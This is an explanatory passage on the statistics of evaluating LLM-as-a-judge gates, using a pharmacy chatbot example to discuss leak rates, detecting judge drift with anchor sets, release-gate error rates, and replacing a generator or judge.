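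Even 100 cases leave a lot of uncertainty about the leak rate. If 30 of them are ungrounded and the gate lets six of those through, the measured leak rate is 20%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 39%. In a first check with nine ungrounded cases and two leaks, the interval is 3% to 60%. The smaller test can show that a judge is useless, but it is too imprecise for choosing a threshold.

Staff can't save work by taking the 30 ungrounded answers from those the gate has blocked, because none of those leaked and the measured leak rate would be zero.

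### Worse answers or a changed judge?

Suppose the average score of the pharmacy's answers falls from 0.88 to 0.80. The generator may have got worse, or the provider may have changed the judge. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li separates these explanations with an anchor set, a collection of old answers with human labels. After every five live answers, the current judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again. The anchors never change, so if their scores move by more than chance would explain, the judge must have changed.

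The hard part is deciding how large a change in the anchor scores should raise an alarm. A common method compares the most recent anchor scores with the original ones after each new score, and raises an alarm if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. A single test of this kind has a 5% risk of a false alarm, but the overall risk grows when a monitor repeats the test hundreds of times. In Li's simulations, this rolling test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

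Li uses a test that an operator may read at any time, which works like a series of bets against the judge being unchanged. It takes the gap between the judge's score and the human label, and converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 by adding 1 and halving the result. Suppose the pharmacy's judge originally scored the anchors 0.04 below their labels on average, which gives a baseline of 0.48. The test starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each anchor by

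1 + λ × (baseline − latest gap)

Here λ is the size of the bet, which may depend only on earlier results. If the judge hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 5% chance that the stake ever reaches 20, however long the test runs and however often someone checks it. A second stake, with the sign reversed, tests whether the judge has become more lenient. Together, the two stakes have at most a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

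If the judge becomes 0.10 stricter, the average converted gap falls to 0.43. With λ at 1, the multiplier averages 1.05, and the stake would reach 20 after about 62 anchors, or 310 live answers. Individual gaps vary, so a real alarm would usually take longer.

A separate test watches the live answers for falling scores. With the settings behind the main results, the rule for explaining an alarm is:

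- If only the anchor alarm sounds, the judge has changed.
- If both alarms sound, and the anchor alarm comes first or no more than 300 answers after the live one, the judge has changed.
- If the live alarm sounds and the anchors stay quiet for the next 300 answers, the system has got worse.

Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 responses from an AI assistant, with any change coming after the first 300. Each row of the table covers 60 simulated streams.

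| What changed | No alarm | System blamed | Judge blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 | 0 | 2 |
| System got worse | 17 | 41 | 2 |
| New judge version | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Stricter judge prompt | 0 | 3 | 57 |
| Stricter judge prompt and worse system | 0 | 7 | 53 |

The 60 detections in the third row all involve the change from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, on different random streams. The new judge was more lenient, and the live test detects only falling scores, so the rule had little opportunity to attribute the change to the system.

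The stricter prompt is a better test of the rule because it lowered the live scores too. The rule returned the verdict "judge" in 110 of 120 runs. In half of those 120 runs the system had also got worse, and Li still counts "judge" as correct there because a changed judge's scores aren't reliable evidence about the system. An operator who gets this verdict should still check the generator.

On a second dataset, of summaries, the method detected the same version change in 50 of 60 runs and identified the judge as the cause in all 120 runs with the stricter prompt. The paper's text gives this second result as 240 of 240, but its table has only 120 runs. The rolling test raised false alarms on 67% of the unchanged streams.

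These results needed 200 anchors. With 50 anchors and one rescored every 20 answers, the method detected the version change in only four of 60 runs. Li also simulated a larger change in the judge, this time with a waiting period of only 50 answers in the rule. With the smaller set, the method often detected the change too late, and the rule wrongly attributed it to the system in 48 of 60 runs. Too few anchors can therefore be worse than none, because the operator gets a confident but wrong explanation.

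Even with the larger set, detecting the version change took a median of 498 answers. That is about half a day for a pharmacy with 1,000 answers a day and ten days for one with 50. If the gate already judges every answer, rescoring the anchors adds 20% to the number of judge calls.

The test also measures only the average gap, so it could miss an update that lowers the scores of grounded answers and raises those of ungrounded ones by amounts that cancel out. Separate tests for grounded and ungrounded anchors would detect this.

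### What old answers can't reveal

Anchors are old answers, so they can't show that the judge makes more mistakes on a new generator's answers. When the pharmacy in the earlier example replaced its generator, both of the gate's error rates rose. The anchor scores would have stayed the same because the judge hadn't changed, while the live scores would probably have fallen. Anyone following the rule would then have attributed the fall to the system, although the new model's answers were better grounded.

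Only fresh labels can reveal this. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) note that the relationship between scores and quality can differ between two generators even when they answer the same questions, because the judge may be biased towards one writing style. They estimate the relationship on one generator, then check it on each new one with a small labelled sample. If the predicted and actual average quality differ by more than chance would explain, they re-estimate the relationship for the new generator or make no claim about its quality.

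They tried this on 4,961 prompts. The original relationship held for three variants of the generator but overestimated the quality of a fourth, deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31 on average. That failure was easy to detect, and the reference labels came from GPT-5 instead of people.

The pharmacy's case shows how few labels such a check can need. The old error rates imply that 85% of the new model's answers are grounded. If staff label 100 random answers from the new model and find 98 grounded, the 95% interval is 93% to almost 100%, so the old rates clearly don't apply. Two ungrounded answers are too few to measure the new leak rate, but the sample is enough to show that the pharmacy has to measure again.

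*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses LLM judges to check short explanations of why it recommends a title. If an explanation fails, the generator can revise it up to three times before the software drops it. During online tests, Netflix collected fresh labels every week by having at least three people rate each of about 300 explanations. The sample included explanations that passed at once, passed after revision or never passed, with extra weight on new titles.

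The judge and each rater are scored on how well they match the majority label. An alarm sounds if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the raters' average. If three raters score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the limit is 0.80. Comparing the judge with the raters allows for weeks when the explanations are hard to rate, but a standard deviation from only three scores is very uncertain. If all three raters scored 0.90, a judge with 0.89 would set off the alarm.

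No alarm went off during a five-week test with tens of millions of members, so the response to an alarm has not been tested in live use. The weekly ratings were still useful, because people noticed problems that did not show up in the agreement scores. For example, some explanations compared two comedy specials that had similar tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

If the share of explanations that pass at the first attempt falls and stays low, Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator has become worse. A stricter judge would cause the same fall, so an operator should check the human labels before concluding that the generator is at fault.

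### Checking a new judge before the switch

An operator who knows that a new judge version is coming can test it first. Zhang and Yang propose three checks, one for each kind of version change they describe. Both versions score the same set of anchors several times, and the operator applies the checks in this order:

| Check | Cut-off | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | One score makes up more than half of all scores, or the average scores of good and bad items differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Don't use the new judge |
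| Reordering | The versions agree with each other on the order less than either agrees with itself on a second run | Score everything again with the new judge, or keep the old one |
| Shift | More than 10% of pass-or-fail decisions differ | Adjust the scores using the anchors |

They chose the cut-offs by convention, after seeing some of their data. They then tried the collapse and shift cut-offs on the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, using the 48 test proposals.

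| Switch | Difference between good and bad proposals, in standard deviations | Decisions that differed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 3.52 → 3.11 | 12.5% | adjust the scores |
| DeepSeek flash → pro | 1.78 → 2.12 | 16.7% | adjust the scores |

Neither new judge had collapsed, but both changed enough decisions to need an adjustment. The 12.5% for GPT is based on only six of 48 proposals, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 25%. The small test correctly showed a problem but greatly understated it, since the figure was 33% on the larger set of 220 proposals.

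The table omits the reordering check, which the GPT switch would have failed. On a scale where 1 means the same order, the two versions agreed at 0.85, while repeated runs of the same version agreed at 0.89 for one and 0.92 for the other. The earlier Qwen, Gemma and Mistral updates would also have failed. Applied literally, the rule would have required the operator to rescore or keep the old judge in all four cases, rather than adjust the scores. The cut-off doesn't allow for chance variation, so it probably needs a margin.

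About 24 anchors were enough to reproduce the full result at least 94% of the time for the Qwen and Gemma updates. The anchors must include both known good and known bad items, because a small random set may contain too few of one kind to compare. Zhang and Yang recommend a larger test when the share of changed decisions is close to 10%.

The collapse check needs care with groundedness scores because most of the pharmacy's answers are grounded, so a good claim-by-claim judge could correctly give more than half of them a 1. Using a set with equal numbers of grounded and ungrounded answers reduces this problem, but a judge that gives every grounded answer a 1 would still give half the set the same score, which is exactly the limit.

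### How often a release gate misses a worse version

A release gate must decide from a limited number of cases whether a new version is worse. In the simulation by Zeloni and colleagues, the old version passes 86.5% of cases on average, and the new one is either five points worse, equally good or five points better. A naive rule releases the new version if its measured pass rate is no more than three points lower. AGO instead uses the probability that the true pass rate has dropped by more than three points. It sends the version to a person at the stricter limit of 40% used here, and blocks it at 80% or more.

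With 200 cases per version, the results were:

| True change | Naive rule releases | AGO releases | AGO sends to a person | AGO blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

AGO still released more than a fifth of the worse versions and held back 24% of the unchanged ones. With the milder 50% limit, it did no better than the naive rule at catching worse versions.

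The main problem is too few cases. With 200 per version, the measured difference has a standard error of about 3.6 points. A version that is five points worse still passes the naive rule about 29% of the time, because chance only has to shift the measured difference by two points in its favor. Reducing this to 5% would take about 1,800 cases per version. Asking both versions the same questions and comparing the results question by question can reduce the number of cases needed, because a hard question tends to affect both versions. AGO's calculation treats the two sets of results as independent.

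The simulation also assumes that every pass or fail is correct. With the pharmacy's judge, whose Youden's J is 0.70, a five-point drop in grounded answers would look like a drop of 3.5 points. The naive rule would then release about 44% of the worse versions.

*RAGWarrant* (Krueger, Krause and Pocquette, 2026) puts the burden of proof on the new version. The operator sets the largest acceptable loss of quality before the test. The gate releases the new version only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss and it is clearly cheaper or faster. If the interval includes both acceptable and unacceptable losses, the result is "inconclusive".

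In AGO's simulation, the quality requirement alone, with a three-point limit and a 95% interval, would release fewer than 1% of the worse versions but only about 14% of the unchanged ones. An operator with 200 cases would therefore get "inconclusive" most of the time.

### Replacing the generator

Suppose the pharmacy tests the new generator from the earlier example on 1,000 recent questions. Both generators answer each question from the same evidence, but customers receive only the old generator's answers. The same judge scores both answers, with the threshold at 0.8.

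The gate treats the two answers differently for 220 questions. Staff label the new generator's answers to all 220 and to a random quarter of the other 780. The table includes the true number of ungrounded answers, which the pharmacy wouldn't know.

| Old answer → new answer | New answers | Truly ungrounded | Labelled | Found ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes → blocked | 146 | 6 | 146 | 6 |
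| blocked → passes | 74 | 2 | 74 | 2 |
| blocked → blocked | 60 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| passes → passes | 720 | 8 | 180 | 2 |

Each answer in the random sample stands for four, so the estimated number of ungrounded answers is 6 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 20. Of these, 2 + 8 = 10 are leaks, a leak rate of 50%. The same weighting gives a false-block rate of 20%. Staff label 415 answers instead of 1,000, and the random sample lets them find leaks where both answers pass, which is where most leaks occur.

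The pharmacy then uses the weighted labels to choose a new threshold, with a leak counting as much as 20 false blocks:

| Threshold | Leaks | False blocks | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| no gate | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 35 | 335 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 80 | 320 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 196 | 396 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 490 | 590 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.7. To test it on answers that were not used to choose it, staff label another 500 random answers from the new generator. The gate blocks 41 of the 490 grounded answers, a false-block rate of 8% with a 95% interval of 6% to 11%. It lets through six of the ten ungrounded answers, but the 95% interval for that leak rate runs from 26% to 88%.

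The pharmacy can now be confident that the lower threshold has fixed most of the false blocks, but it still knows little about leaks. The old generator had a total cost of 295, so the new one isn't clearly an improvement once the gate is included. The pharmacy could keep the old generator while it labels more answers, or look for a judge that scores the new one's answers more accurately. If it switches, it should add the new generator's labelled answers to its anchor set.

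### Replacing the judge

Suppose the pharmacy keeps its original generator but replaces the judge. The new judge can score the original 1,000 labelled answers straight away. The pharmacy runs the checks for collapse and reordering, then tries different thresholds and finds that 0.7 costs the least with the new judge.

Those labels helped to choose the threshold, so the final test needs new answers. Both judges score another 1,000, the old one with its threshold of 0.8 and the new one with 0.7. This time they judge the same answers, so when they disagree about an answer, a single label shows which judge was right.

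| Decisions | Answers | Grounded | Ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both block | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Only the old judge blocks | 53 | 50 | 3 |
| Only the new judge blocks | 27 | 20 | 7 |
| Both pass | 840 | 835 | 5 |

Staff label all 80 disagreements and a random fifth of the 920 agreements, 264 answers in total. The disagreements alone are enough to compare the judges. The new judge avoids 50 of the old one's false blocks but adds 20 of its own, so it makes 30 fewer false blocks overall. It also catches seven ungrounded answers that the old judge missed but misses three that the old judge caught, so it has four fewer leaks.

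But the disagreements don't give the new judge's error rates, because they leave out every mistake that both judges make. The table shows what the pharmacy would conclude from different sets of labels, assuming the random sample has the same proportions as the full set.

| Labels used | New judge's false-block rate | New judge's leak rate |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements only | 29% (20 of 70) | 30% (3 of 10) |
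| Disagreements, with every agreement assumed correct | 2% (20 of 910) | 3% (3 of 90) |
| Disagreements plus the weighted random sample | 7% (65 of 950) | 16% (8 of 50) |

The first method makes the new judge look far worse than it is, because the judges disagree mostly on difficult answers. The second treats the judges' 45 shared false blocks and five shared leaks as correct decisions, so it makes the new judge look far better than it is.

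Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an imperfect one. Some give a further test only to patients whose first two results conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of such methods, reports that experts generally advise against this because it biases the estimates.

Labelling only the cases where two models disagree can work if other reliable information makes up for the missing labels. *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation* compared an updated diagnostic model with its predecessor, and experts reviewed only 307 of 4,302 cases. The new model correctly classified an estimated 87.5% of negative cases, close to the 88.9% from a separate validation. The interval around the estimate was wider because the calculation also relied on other uncertain figures.

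The pharmacy could do something similar if it already knew that the old judge wrongly blocks 95 of these 950 grounded answers. Subtracting the 30 false blocks that the new judge avoids gives 65, the correct number for the new judge. But if the old judge's rates were out of date, the rates calculated for the new judge would be wrong too. The random sample protects against this.

The difference in false blocks, 50 against 20, is too large to be due to chance, but the difference in leaks, seven against three, could easily be chance. The pharmacy can adopt the new judge to block fewer good answers. It would need many more labelled ungrounded answers to know whether the new judge also lets fewer invented ones through.
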